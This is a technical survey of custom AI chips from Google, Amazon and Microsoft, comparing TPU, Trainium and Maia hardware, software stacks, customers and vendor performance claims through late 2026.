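In November 2026 Google added two systems that use the same silicon. One of them, TPU 8i Max, puts two TPU 8i chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. This doubles the arithmetic, SRAM and memory bandwidth of each package, so the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic stays the same. It also fits twice as many chips into a rack. Google intends TPU 8i Max for models with very long contexts.

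TPU 8tx uses the TPU 8t chip for inference on confidential data. Companies usually encrypt data in storage and on the network, but they must decrypt it before a model can process it. According to *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026), TPU 8tx keeps the decrypted data and the model's weights in an isolated area of the hardware. It has AMD host processors in place of Google's own and uses the Boardfly network. Google is selling its training chip for inference, which supports its statement that both designs can handle training and inference.

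In April, Google promised general availability of TPU 8t and 8i later in the year. In mid-November, Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed every eighth-generation system as "coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest TPU that any cloud customer could order.

### Training Gemini on TPUs

Google trains and runs Gemini and its video model Veo on TPUs, according to *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026). Meta, by contrast, has no chip mainly for training language models. Tom's Hardware wrote after Meta's March announcement that developers still overwhelmingly used high-end GPU clusters to create frontier models, but Gemini shows that such models can be trained without GPUs.

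Google also designs its chips with help from Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini. For the eighth generation, the two teams chose the amount of SRAM in TPU 8i to suit the caches of reasoning models in large-scale use, and the bandwidth of the Virgo network to suit training models with a trillion weights. A chip vendor has to learn what models need from its customers. But Google still has to guess its models' needs several years ahead, and it releases new chips less often than Meta plans to.

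### From renting TPUs to selling them

For years outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, writes that customers can now also install them in their own data centres. He puts the number of TPU customers at nearly 100, including AI developers, trading firms, retailers and universities. This makes Google a more direct competitor of Nvidia, because companies can now use TPUs without moving their work to Google's cloud.

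Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and also uses Amazon's chips, has made the largest known commitment to TPUs. It agreed to use up to one million of them, according to Briefly's *Google launches long-awaited Ironwood TPU for AI inferencing*. One million Ironwoods would fill 108 pods and draw about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the size of Meta's initial commitment to Broadcom. The million is a maximum, so it gives little indication of how many TPUs Anthropic has installed. Meta has also become a customer and uses TPUs to run models for its own services.

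Google also publishes results from smaller customers. The trading firm Citadel Securities ran its research workloads two to four times as fast on Ironwood at 30% lower cost, though Google doesn't name the firm's previous hardware. Lightricks, which makes creative software, completed 40% more training steps a day on a video model with 13 billion weights, but it had to move its code to JAX, Google's programming framework, to do so. Most AI developers use PyTorch, and switching can cost them more than cheaper chips would save.

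### Running PyTorch models on TPUs

Google's earlier way to run PyTorch on TPUs, PyTorch/XLA, used the XLA compiler to turn a model into instructions for the chip. PyTorch/XLA required every chip to run exactly the same program. Real PyTorch programs often break this rule in small ways, for instance by having the first process do extra work to record results. Developers had to find and remove such differences before their code would run properly.

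TorchTPU, which Google developed with Meta's PyTorch team, allows these differences. Where necessary, it separates the communication steps from the rest of the program so that the chips still exchange data correctly. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) announced its release as open-source software on 20 October 2026. In the simplest case, a developer only has to change the device setting to "tpu".

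Like Meta's software for MTIA, TorchTPU can run a model one operation at a time or compile it first. It also has a mode between the two, which merges neighbouring operations as the program runs. Basile and colleagues report that this is 50% to over 100% faster than running the operations separately, and the developer doesn't have to change anything. For full speed, PyTorch records the whole model and XLA compiles it so that the chips communicate while they calculate.

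TorchTPU also matters for inference, because many companies serve their models with vLLM or a similar open-source program called SGLang. In July 2026, SGLang still ran on TPUs only through JAX, according to LMSYS (2026). Earlier software for vLLM could run unmodified PyTorch models, but it translated them through JAX first. In October, Google announced versions of both programs that use PyTorch directly. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta was already using the SGLang version in production.

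Google has tested training with TorchTPU on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). When it trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, the chips reached up to 52% of their peak arithmetic speed. Zenteiq.ai, an Indian AI company, more than quadrupled its inference throughput with the new software. Neither result includes a comparison with GPUs.

A model that runs on a TPU without changes may still run slowly. Many PyTorch models use attention heads that are 64 numbers wide, but current TPUs work best with 128 or 256. A head of 64 fills only a quarter of the width of Ironwood's 256-by-256 array. Widening the heads means changing the model and usually retraining it. Engineers also need to replace kernels hand-written for Nvidia's GPUs, and can write the new ones in Pallas, Google's language for TPU kernels.

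Language models cause a further problem because their inputs keep changing size. XLA compiles a program for fixed dimensions and may have to recompile it when the batch or the text gets longer, which happens constantly during decode. In April 2026, Basile and colleagues were still working on a version of XLA that could accept a range of sizes.

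## Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia

Amazon started with separate chips for training AI models and running them. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduced Inferentia in 2019 only to run trained models. Trainium followed for training. Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, develops both.

### How Trainium took over inference

In December 2024, AWS described Trainium2 as built "for both training and inference", according to TechPowerUp's *Amazon AWS Announces General Availability of Trainium2 Instances*. In 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, presented Trainium as the company's chip for lower-cost inference. Amazon released a second Inferentia chip in 2023 and does not seem to have announced a third. AWS's Neuron software still supports the old chips, so customers can keep using them.

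The numbering also suggests that the two lines have merged. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) calls Trainium3 the company's fourth-generation AI chip. That count works if the first Inferentia was the first generation, and the second Inferentia and the first Trainium, which share a core design, were together the second.

Amazon had a dedicated inference chip, Inferentia, in 2019, but later moved inference work to Trainium, its training chip. This does not fit the March 2026 argument by Tom's Hardware that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had independently converged on dedicated inference chips, which cited Inferentia as part of the evidence. Google, unlike Amazon, split its eighth generation into separate training and inference chips. Amazon has since added a decode-only chip, in December 2026, but it works alongside Trainium3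 and is only in limited preview.

A chip that handles both training and inference suits reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training then favours the successful ones. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, is inference, although it is part of training. Chen and Patel (2026) report in SemiAnalysis's *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic runs both rollouts and its public service on Trainium2 and Trainium3. They add that Trainium used to be better at inference than at research training.

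### The Trainium3 chip

Trainium3 became generally available on 2 December 2025. It has two 3 nm compute dies, 144 GB of HBM with 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth, and 2.52 PFLOPS of FP8 compute. Compared with Trainium2, it has 1.5 times the memory, 1.7 times the bandwidth and twice the FP8 speed.

Both chips have four stacks of HBM, so the extra bandwidth comes from faster memory. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, another SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), explains that Trainium2 used unusually slow stacks from Samsung and that Amazon switched to SK Hynix and Micron.

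Trainium3 has eight large cores, whereas a GPU has many small ones. Each core does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers like those in Google's TPUs. Amazon doubled the size of the array for 8-bit numbers but kept 16-bit speed the same as Trainium2's. Patel and colleagues point out that this suits expert customers, who can train in 8 bits, better than the average developer, who only knows how to train in BF16.

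The chip is also no faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. This matters little for decode, because the chip can store weights in 4 bits and expand them to 8 just before multiplying. In the earlier example, with 70 billion one-byte weights, a single Trainium3 could generate at most 70 tokens per second for one user. With 4-bit weights it could generate up to 140, and arithmetic would become the limit at a batch of 129 instead of 257. Storing weights in 4 bits does not speed up prefill.

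### Why Amazon joins many modest chips

AWS sells access to Trainium3 in UltraServers of up to 144 chips, which together have 20.7 TB of HBM, 706 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 362 PFLOPS of FP8 compute. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* reports that each chip is about half as fast in FP8 as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU, but that a full UltraServer matches a GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's system of 72 such GPUs.

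Amazon says it built the UltraServer because adding servers to a cluster eventually stops making training faster, and a single ordinary server is too small for demanding real-time inference. These limits are a reason to build a large scale-up domain, but not to use small chips. Patel and colleagues attribute Amazon's hardware choices to its aims of minimizing total cost of ownership and deploying as early as possible.

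Smaller chips allow cheaper packaging. Amazon mounts the compute dies and their memory on two organic wiring layers, which cost much less than one large layer of silicon. It also negotiates favorable terms with suppliers. Astera Labs, which makes the switches and signal boosters, gives Amazon the right to buy its shares at a low fixed price as Amazon buys more of its products. Patel and colleagues estimate that this amounts to a discount of about 23%. A similar deal with the cable maker Credo became worth more than the purchases Amazon had to make to earn it.

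Spreading the work over modest chips also lets Amazon use older buildings. The 144-chip UltraServer fills two racks and needs liquid cooling, but Amazon also has an air-cooled version with two racks of 32 chips each. Patel and colleagues expected this 64-chip version to account for most of the Trainium3 chips deployed in 2026, so the advertised 144 is probably not the typical size.

The drawback is that more chips have to exchange more data. Trainium2 connected 64 chips in a 4 by 4 by 4 torus, where the farthest chips are six hops apart. Like Google's torus, this suited conventional models better than mixture-of-experts models, whose traffic filled the links as batches grew. Amazon therefore added switches to Trainium3. The first switches available had few ports, so a message may still need three hops in the 64-chip version and four in the 144-chip version. Amazon designed the racks so that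 it can later swap in switches with more ports.

The links between the two racks of an UltraServer are much slower than those within each rack. Only 16 of a chip's 144 active data lanes lead to the other rack, and they carry about 128 GB/s of the chip's 1.2 TB/s total. Engineers can work around this by keeping all of a layer's experts in one rack and using the slower links for less demanding exchanges. Patel and colleagues judge that 64 chips are enough for decode with models of 2 to 3 trillion weights, and that the larger version helps meaningfully above 4 trillion.

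Each chip has 16 more lanes that Amazon keeps as spares. Using them for extra bandwidth would help training very little, because a large job always includes some racks with broken lanes, and the other racks have to wait for the slowest. As spares, they could let technicians replace a switch while the rack keeps working. Operators of Nvidia's GB200 racks have to clear all work from the rack before replacing a switch.

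### Price and performance claims

Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) contains most of the company's claims. The figure for customer savings comes from Amazon's October 2026 earnings call, as 鲍 (2026) reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Up to 4.4 times the compute | Trainium2 UltraServer |
| Almost 4 times the memory bandwidth | Trainium2 UltraServer |
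| 4 times the energy efficiency | Trainium2 UltraServer |
| Training and inference costs up to 50% lower for Anthropic, Ricoh and four other customers | not stated |
| Video generation 4 times as fast at half the cost, for the start-up Decart | GPUs, type not named |
| Customers saved over $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 with Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's CPU | not stated |

More than half of the 4.4-fold gain comes from having more chips. The new UltraServer has 2.25 times as many chips as the old one (144 versus 64), and each chip is twice as fast. Patel and colleagues write that Amazon doubled the 8-bit speed within the same power budget, which would make the chip only twice as efficient. The claimed fourfold gain in energy efficiency must therefore refer to something other than peak arithmetic per watt.

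Better evidence comes from AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays real sessions of AI coding agents. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, report that at every response speed, air-cooled Trainium3 systems had higher performance per dollar of total cost of ownership than every other accelerator tested except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 led the GB300 NVL72 by 4% in one setup and, in its best result, delivered 2.28 times as much performance per dollar. The test used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion weights in a 4-bit format.

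One reason for the result is that Trainium3 uses its bandwidth well. Chen and colleagues measured data transfers between HBM and SRAM and found that the chip reaches its peak rate even when transfers are small, which Nvidia's GPUs cannot do. A chip with lower rated bandwidth can therefore use a larger share of it.

Nvidia's system produced the first token faster, which matters for coding agents because their prompts are very long. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) gives a median of about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request. Results on such requests may not apply to a chatbot that writes long answers to short questions.

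Amazon submitted the test results itself, according to Faisal, and Chen and colleagues thank Annapurna's engineers for helping to validate their experiments. The cost advantage depends on SemiAnalysis's estimate of what each system costs to own. The GB300 was also about to be superseded, as AWS began renting out Vera Rubin systems on 1 December, days after SemiAnalysis published its results.

### Trainium3SR, a chip for decode

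Amazon announced Trainium3SR on the same day, at its annual re:Invent conference. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes a system in which Trainium3 handles prefill and a new chip with a large SRAM handles decode. Earlier in the year, Amazon had turned to the chip company Cerebras for very fast inference on Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that it released at the conference. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion for each token. The model generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with Trainium3SR.

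At 4 bits per weight, reading 55 billion weights 2,200 times a second takes about 60 TB/s of memory bandwidth, roughly the combined total of twelve Trainium3 chips. A full UltraServer has far more. Delay is probably the harder constraint, because each token has to pass through every layer in less than half a millisecond unless the software produces several tokens at once.

This speed is likely to be expensive. Ergo's weights total 550 GB at 4 bits. Fitting them entirely in SRAM would take more than a thousand chips at the 512 MB per chip that Davies and colleagues assumed. Amazon is therefore more likely to use Trainium3SR for customers who will pay for fast answers than as a general replacement for Trainium3.

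### Trainium4

Amazon announced Trainium4 in December 2025, targeting six times Trainium3's compute and four times its memory bandwidth. A year later it raised both targets. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that Trainium4 will have ten times Trainium3's 4-bit compute, five times its bandwidth and twice its memory, and that it should reach production in the second half of 2027. That works out to about 25 PFLOPS, 24.5 TB/s and 288 GB per chip.

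The tenfold comparison favors Trainium4 because Trainium3 runs no faster in 4-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit. If Trainium4 is twice as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, its 8-bit speed will rise only fivefold, in line with its bandwidth. Amazon also says the chip will be twice as power-efficient. If that referred to 4-bit arithmetic, ten times the compute would require five times the power, so Amazon is probably measuring efficiency another way.

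Patel and colleagues expected eight stacks of HBM4. To meet the bandwidth target, each would have to supply about 3.1 TB/s, almost twice the figure Ma and Patterson give for an HBM4 stack.

Meta is shifting its main chip towards decode, but Amazon is not. With 4-bit weights, Trainium4 will need a batch of about 257 requests to keep its arithmetic units busy, twice as many as Trainium3, whereas Meta's MTIA 450 and 500 need fewer than their predecessor. Amazon seems to want Trainium4 to keep handling both prefill and decode, with SRAM chips for the fastest decode.

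Trainium4's scale-up domain will include up to 1,152 chips, eight times as many as a Trainium3 UltraServer, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). Amazon also used AI agents in the design, according to the same report. The agents ran hundreds of power-saving experiments in parallel and improved the efficiency of one important circuit by 30% in less than a week, work that used to take months. Patel and colleagues expected two versions of the chip, one using Nvidia's technology for linking GPUs.

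### Chips deployed, revenue and customers

Amazon (2026) reported in April that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous twelve months, over half of them Trainium. In October, Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million a year, including the Nvidia chips that Amazon continues to buy in large numbers. Trainium's share of the computing power is smaller than its share of the chips, because a Trainium3 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, and a Trainium2 about a quarter.

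Amazon does not report Trainium's revenue separately. In early 2026, annualized revenue for its whole chip business, including Graviton and the Nitro networking and security chips, passed $20 billion. The figure for all of AWS's AI services was just over $15 billion, so a substantial part of the chip revenue must have come from Graviton and Nitro. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) also puts the chip business's revenue at about $50 billion if it stood alone. It reports over $225 billion in customer commitments to Trainium and describes Trainium3 as nearly fully subscribed.

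A few very large customers account for much of this demand. Anthropic has agreed to use up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and OpenAI about 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Uber trains models on Trainium3, and Amazon runs part of Bedrock on it. According to VectorShift's summary of an earnings call, only a handful of customers were using Trainium at large scale in late 2025, and Amazon was counting on Trainium3 to attract more.

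Amazon also plans to sell the chips for use outside its cloud, as Google has already done with its TPUs. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the starting date. Xie and colleagues trace the plan to a reorganisation in December 2025, when Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS into a separate group that reports directly to Jassy.

### Anthropic

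Anthropic is Trainium's most important customer, though it also uses Google's TPUs. In 2025 Jassy called Trainium2 the backbone of the newest generation of Claude models, according to TipRanks' *Amazon.com CEO says AI chip Trainium two landing capacity in larger quantities*. By that autumn, Project Rainier, the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips and was heading for a million, according to VectorShift's summary. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites a March 2026 TechCrunch report that Claude runs on more than a million Trainium chips.

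The evidence is clearest for inference and reinforcement learning, which Chen and Patel specifically report. Amazon says Anthropic will use the 5 gigawatts to train and run its models, but it is unclear how much of Claude's pretraining, the long first stage of training, has taken place on Trainium.

Anthropic's needs have affected how Amazon builds its systems. Trainium2 came in groups of 16 or 64 chips, and Amazon produced mostly the larger groups because Anthropic's models needed them for inference. Other choices in Trainium3 also suit a customer with Anthropic's skills better than a typical one. Most of the racks, for instance, give each chip only 25 GB/s of bandwidth to the rest of the data centre. To train large models at that speed, programmers have to divide the layers among groups of chips, which reduces traffic but makes the code hard to maintain. Patel and colleagues name Anthropic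 as the kind of company that can do this, but they do not report that it asked for the slower network, which also saves Amazon money.

Anthropic's success with Trainium is limited evidence of how well the chips would suit other companies, because Anthropic runs its own inference software on them and has written all of its own kernels. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on that stake in the first quarter of 2026, so the two companies have more reason to make the partnership work than an ordinary buyer and seller.

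### The Neuron software

Neuron is Amazon's software for Trainium and Inferentia. It includes a compiler, libraries for communication between chips, and NKI, a language for writing kernels. AWS says customers can run existing PyTorch and JAX code on it without changes.

That was far from true of the older version. Like Google's early TPU software, it relied on PyTorch/XLA, and it had no proper eager mode for debugging. Developers also had to add special commands to their training code and replace PyTorch's standard tools for splitting a model across chips. Chen and Patel say this put off many researchers.

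The new version, TorchNeuron, works much more like PyTorch on a GPU. In the simplest case, a developer changes the device setting from "cuda" to "neuron". AWS hired the engineer who had led Google's equivalent project. Chen and Patel tried the software on Trainium3 for several weeks and liked it. They rated its profiler, which shows what each part of the chip is doing and when, well above those of Nvidia and AMD. But they ran into a few bugs and found Neuron far less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

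A model with unusual operations needs more work. Engineers have to rewrite its Nvidia GPU kernels in NKI and decide how to divide the model so that most traffic stays within a rack. At launch, Neuron presented each Trainium3 as four or eight separate devices. Expert kernel writers like this control, but most researchers would rather treat the chip as a single device. Amazon planned to support this single-device view by mid-2026.

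Models in Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, may also need converting. In NVFP4, every 16 numbers share a scaling factor that can be adjusted in fine steps. Trainium3's MX4 format uses one factor for every 32 numbers and requires it to be a power of two, which causes larger rounding errors. Trainium3 can store NVFP4 weights, but software must convert them before the chip can multiply them. Patel and colleagues warn that this could become a serious weakness if more developers use NVFP4 in training, as some leading labs already do.

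Amazon is open-sourcing most of Neuron in the hope that outside developers will improve it. Patel and colleagues argue that CUDA's strength comes less from Nvidia's engineers than from the millions of developers who have built on it.

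## Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft was the last of the four companies to announce its own AI chip. It announced Maia 100 in November 2023, eight years after Google began using its first TPU and five years after Amazon announced Inferentia. Maia 200 followed in January 2026. Microsoft plans to deploy a third chip, Maia 300, in much larger numbers from 2027.

### Maia 100 and the delay of its successor

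Microsoft built Maia 100 to run AI workloads in Azure, its cloud service. The chip, also known as Athena, was made on a 5 nm process, according to Neowin's *Microsoft announces Maia 200, its 2nd-gen AI accelerator for cost-efficient inference*. When Maia 100 launched, SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia's GPUs to still make up most of Microsoft's AI hardware in the medium term.

It is unclear how many Maia 100 chips Microsoft installed. Some of them probably ran real workloads, because NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* mentions that Microsoft reportedly ran the chip at 500 watts in production. Maia 100 also used two number formats Microsoft had invented, MX6 and MX9. Maia 200 replaced both with standard 4-bit and 8-bit formats, which make it easier to move models over from other chips.

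In June 2025 The Information reported that mass production of Microsoft's next chip, Maia 200, had slipped by at least six months, from 2025 into 2026, because of unplanned design changes, a shortage of staff and high turnover. Scott Guthrie, Microsoft's cloud chief, writes in *Maia 200* that models were running within days of the first packaged chips arriving, and that the first racks were in a data centre in less than half the time comparable programmes took. If both accounts are right, Microsoft lost the time earlier, while it was designing the chip.

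### The design of Maia 200

Microsoft's engineers call Maia 200 the company's first chip and system designed specifically for inference. Dighe and Levin (2026), in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, give most of the specifications:

| | Maia 200 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 3 nm |
| HBM | 216 GB at 7 TB/s |
| SRAM | 272 MB |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 10.1 PFLOPS |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 5.1 PFLOPS |
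| 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) | 1.3 PFLOPS |
| Power | 750 W |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 1.4 TB/s in each direction |
| Largest scale-up domain | 6,144 chips |

The chip's arithmetic speeds are the clearest sign that Microsoft did not intend it for training large models. Its matrix multipliers handle 8-, 6- and 4-bit numbers. BF16 arithmetic, which many developers still use for training, runs on a separate, more flexible unit at an eighth of the 4-bit speed.

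Like Meta's MTIA 450, Maia 200 can combine 8-bit intermediate values with 4-bit weights, which speeds up decode. In the earlier example with 70 billion weights, a single chip could generate at most 100 tokens per second for one user with 8-bit weights, and 200 with 4-bit weights. A circuit in front of the multipliers expands short numbers to the required length as they arrive, so the conversion takes no extra time.

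Microsoft designed Maia 200 for inference, but the chip has a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to its memory bandwidth. With 8-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic, it needs a batch size of about 360 to keep its multipliers busy, compared with 313 for Google's Ironwood and 326 for Meta's general-purpose MTIA 400. This balance helps with prefill, which takes at least 55 milliseconds for a 2,000-token prompt in 8-bit arithmetic and about half that in 4-bit.

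It helps much less with decode. With one-byte weights and 8,000 tokens of context per user, the chip has room for 111 users. Reading all of its memory takes 31 milliseconds per step, while the arithmetic takes about 3 milliseconds. Each user would get at most 32 tokens per second, and the multipliers would be idle about 90% of the time.

The extra arithmetic is more useful when batches can be large. A mixture-of-experts model running on many chips can form large batches by pooling tokens from all their users. Large batches are also possible when generating synthetic training data, one of the jobs Microsoft plans for the chip. No user is waiting for the output, so the operator can choose the batch size for throughput alone, as long as the KV caches fit.

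### Moving data inside the chip

Maia 200's SRAM has two levels. The chip's smallest computing unit is a tile, which contains a matrix multiplier, a more flexible processor for other operations, and its own SRAM. Several tiles form a cluster and share a larger SRAM.

On Maia 200, software controls which data stays near the computing units, usually when the compiler prepares the model. In many other processors, the hardware controls this. Separate transfer engines fetch the next block of data while the tiles work on the current one. Each engine and computing unit has its own queue of instructions and waits only for a signal that its data is ready.

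This arrangement makes timing more predictable but leaves more work to programmers. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that engineers must tune their kernels to the hardware to get the best performance. They can write kernels in Triton, which Meta also uses for MTIA, or in NPL, Microsoft's own low-level language, which gives them full control over where data goes.

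The SRAM is far too small to hold a large language model. Its 272 MB could hold 0.4% of the 70 GB of weights in the example, or the KV cache for about 1,700 tokens of Llama 3 70B. It is mainly useful for holding intermediate results that the chip would otherwise write to HBM and read back. During attention, for instance, the tiles can keep blocks of queries, keys, values and unfinished scores in their own SRAM. When several clusters need the same weights, the chip reads them from HBM once and sends a copy to each cluster.

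At Hot Chips in August 2026, Microsoft showed matrix multiplications running close to the theoretical limit, both when memory was the bottleneck and when arithmetic was. Attention was further from the limit, peaking at 1.65 PFLOPS, only about a third of the chip's 8-bit peak. Softmax may be part of the reason, and Microsoft has added instructions for it to Maia 300. The attention result is still above the chip's BF16 peak, so the test must have used formats shorter than 16 bits for at least some of the work.

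### One Ethernet network

Large AI clusters usually have two networks, a very fast one within each scale-up domain and a slower one between domains. Maia 200 uses a single Ethernet network for both, so Microsoft can buy standard switches from several suppliers. The network interface is on the processor die, so the servers need no separate network cards. Microsoft has added its own protocol, which spreads each transfer over several routes and avoids congested ones.

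The network has three levels. Four chips in a tray connect directly to one another, switches connect the 48 chips in a rack, and a second layer of switches connects up to 128 racks.

The direct links matter most for decode, when the chips exchange data often and each trip through a switch adds delay. A group of four chips has 864 GB of HBM, which could hold DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB of one-byte weights and leave 193 GB, enough for the compressed caches of about 340 users with 8,000 tokens each. Much of the most frequent traffic could then stay within the tray.

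Dighe and Levin justify the cheaper network by arguing that inference needs only moderate synchronisation, without the extreme all-to-all traffic of training. Their argument is less convincing for mixture-of-experts models, which need AllToAll exchanges in every layer. ServeTheHome reports that AllToAll reached at most 655 GB/s in Microsoft's tests, compared with almost 1.3 TB/s for AllReduce.

Even the lower figure is far above the speed of an ordinary data-centre network. By Zhao and colleagues' method, it would allow DeepSeek-V3 about 880 tokens per second per user, compared with 67 at 50 GB/s. The result would be lower if the speed fell as traffic spread over more racks, and ServeTheHome does not say how many chips were in the test.

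### Performance per dollar and per watt

Microsoft claims that Maia 200 delivers 30% more performance per dollar than "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today", which would cut the cost of the same work by about 23%. Meta reported a 44% lower total cost of ownership for MTIA 200 than for GPUs, but that figure is for recommendation models.

Microsoft does not name the hardware in the comparison. Nvidia GPUs are most likely, but the wording could also cover AMD's GPUs or an average of several systems. Microsoft also does not give the model, number format or response speed, all of which can change the result. For instance, a comparison in 4-bit arithmetic would put older chips without 4-bit hardware at a disadvantage. It is also unclear whether "per dollar" means the purchase price or the total cost of ownership. Microsoft pays Nvidia's profit margin on every Nvidia GPU it buys, so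 Maia 200 could do better per dollar without being the better chip.

Microsoft also called Maia 200 the most powerful chip that any hyperscaler had designed for itself. It cited three times the 4-bit performance of Amazon's Trainium3 and higher 8-bit performance than Google's Ironwood. However, Trainium3 is no faster in 4-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit, and Maia 200 is only about twice as fast in 8-bit. Maia 200 is about 10% faster than Ironwood in 8-bit arithmetic, but its memory bandwidth is slightly lower, so Ironwood should be a little faster at decode with 8-bit weights.

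In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Maia 200 was delivering up to 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as "leading GPUs" across features in Teams and Copilot, according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026). The GPUs were again unnamed. The figure is more informative than a ratio of peak speeds because it concerns services that people use. But Microsoft chose the services, and "up to" suggests that some features gained less.

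### Where Maia 200 runs

Microsoft said in January that it had deployed Maia 200 near Des Moines, Iowa, and that a site near Phoenix, Arizona, would be next. In its August report, ServeTheHome still described the company as preparing to deploy the chip, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement unless the early installations were small. By October, Microsoft was reporting deployments in the United States, Europe and Australia.

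Microsoft has expanded its use of Maia 200 more slowly than its January announcement suggested. It said then that the chip would benefit Microsoft 365 Copilot and Foundry, the service through which businesses use AI models on Azure. In October, Microsoft 365 Copilot was running on Maia 200, but Foundry and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot were still due to follow by the end of the year. *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster* (Chiappetta, 2026) describes the Copilot workloads as "limited".

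Maia 200 runs OpenAI models, open-source models, and Microsoft's own MAI models. In January, Microsoft named GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, as one of them. Microsoft also planned to use the chip for reinforcement learning on its own models, which involves a great deal of inference, as it does at Anthropic.

Other models on Azure still depend on Nvidia. Anthropic's Claude models ran on Nvidia's GB300 systems when they became generally available there in June, according to *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure* (Mujtaba, 2026).

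Unlike Google and Amazon, Microsoft does not appear to rent out its chip, Maia 200, directly. Customers use it when Copilot sends their requests to it, perhaps without knowing. Microsoft has invited developers, start-ups and academics to try a preview of its programming tools, which include a simulator and a cost calculator. The tools let outsiders prepare models for the chip, which suggests that Microsoft intends to let outside code run on it eventually.

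### Maia 300

Microsoft announced Maia 300 on 12 October 2026 and plans to begin production deployments in 2027. Nadella called the plan the company's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon". The table combines Microsoft's specifications with the earlier decode formulas. The last two rows assume one-byte weights on a single chip and ignore the KV cache.

| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Process for the compute dies | 3 nm | 2 nm |
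| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| Chips per rack | 48 | 96 |
| Largest scale-up domain | 6,144 chips | 12,288 chips |
| Threshold batch | about 360 | about 190 |
| Decode for one user, 70 billion weights | 100 tokens/s | 257 tokens/s |

Maia 300 corrects its predecessor's shortage of memory bandwidth relative to arithmetic. It has about 2.6 times the bandwidth but at most 36% more arithmetic throughput, according to *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026). If the arithmetic increase is per chip, as it seems to be, the batch size needed to keep the multipliers busy falls by almost half. Meta made a similar change between MTIA 400 and MTIA 450. Maia 300 has the same memory capacity as MTIA 450 and almost the same bandwidth.

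Both chips depend on unusually fast memory. Each of Maia 300's eight HBM4 stacks must supply 2.25 TB/s, 37% more than the stack in Ma and Patterson's figures. Microsoft and Meta will be trying to buy such stacks in the same year.

Maia 300 has four compute chiplets instead of one large die. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that each chiplet uses the nearest HBM stack where possible, because data from the far side of the package takes longer to arrive. The software must therefore decide where to put the data as well as when to move it. The chip can also store numbers in fewer than 3 bits and expand them in hardware. This would speed up decode further, but only for models that can tolerate the loss of precision.

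Microsoft will choose separately how many chips to assign to prefill and to decode. A service that reads long documents needs more chips for prefill, while a chatbot needs more for decode. The KV cache moves from the prefill chips to the decode chips over the same network the chips use for everything else.

Microsoft expects a Maia 300 rack to produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. The new rack has twice as many chips, each with 2.6 times the bandwidth, which accounts for a factor of about five. The rest would have to come from other changes, such as shorter number formats or larger batches. The new rack draws up to 167 kilowatts. Microsoft also claims more than 2.5 times the performance per watt, so the new rack probably uses nearly three times as much power as the old one.

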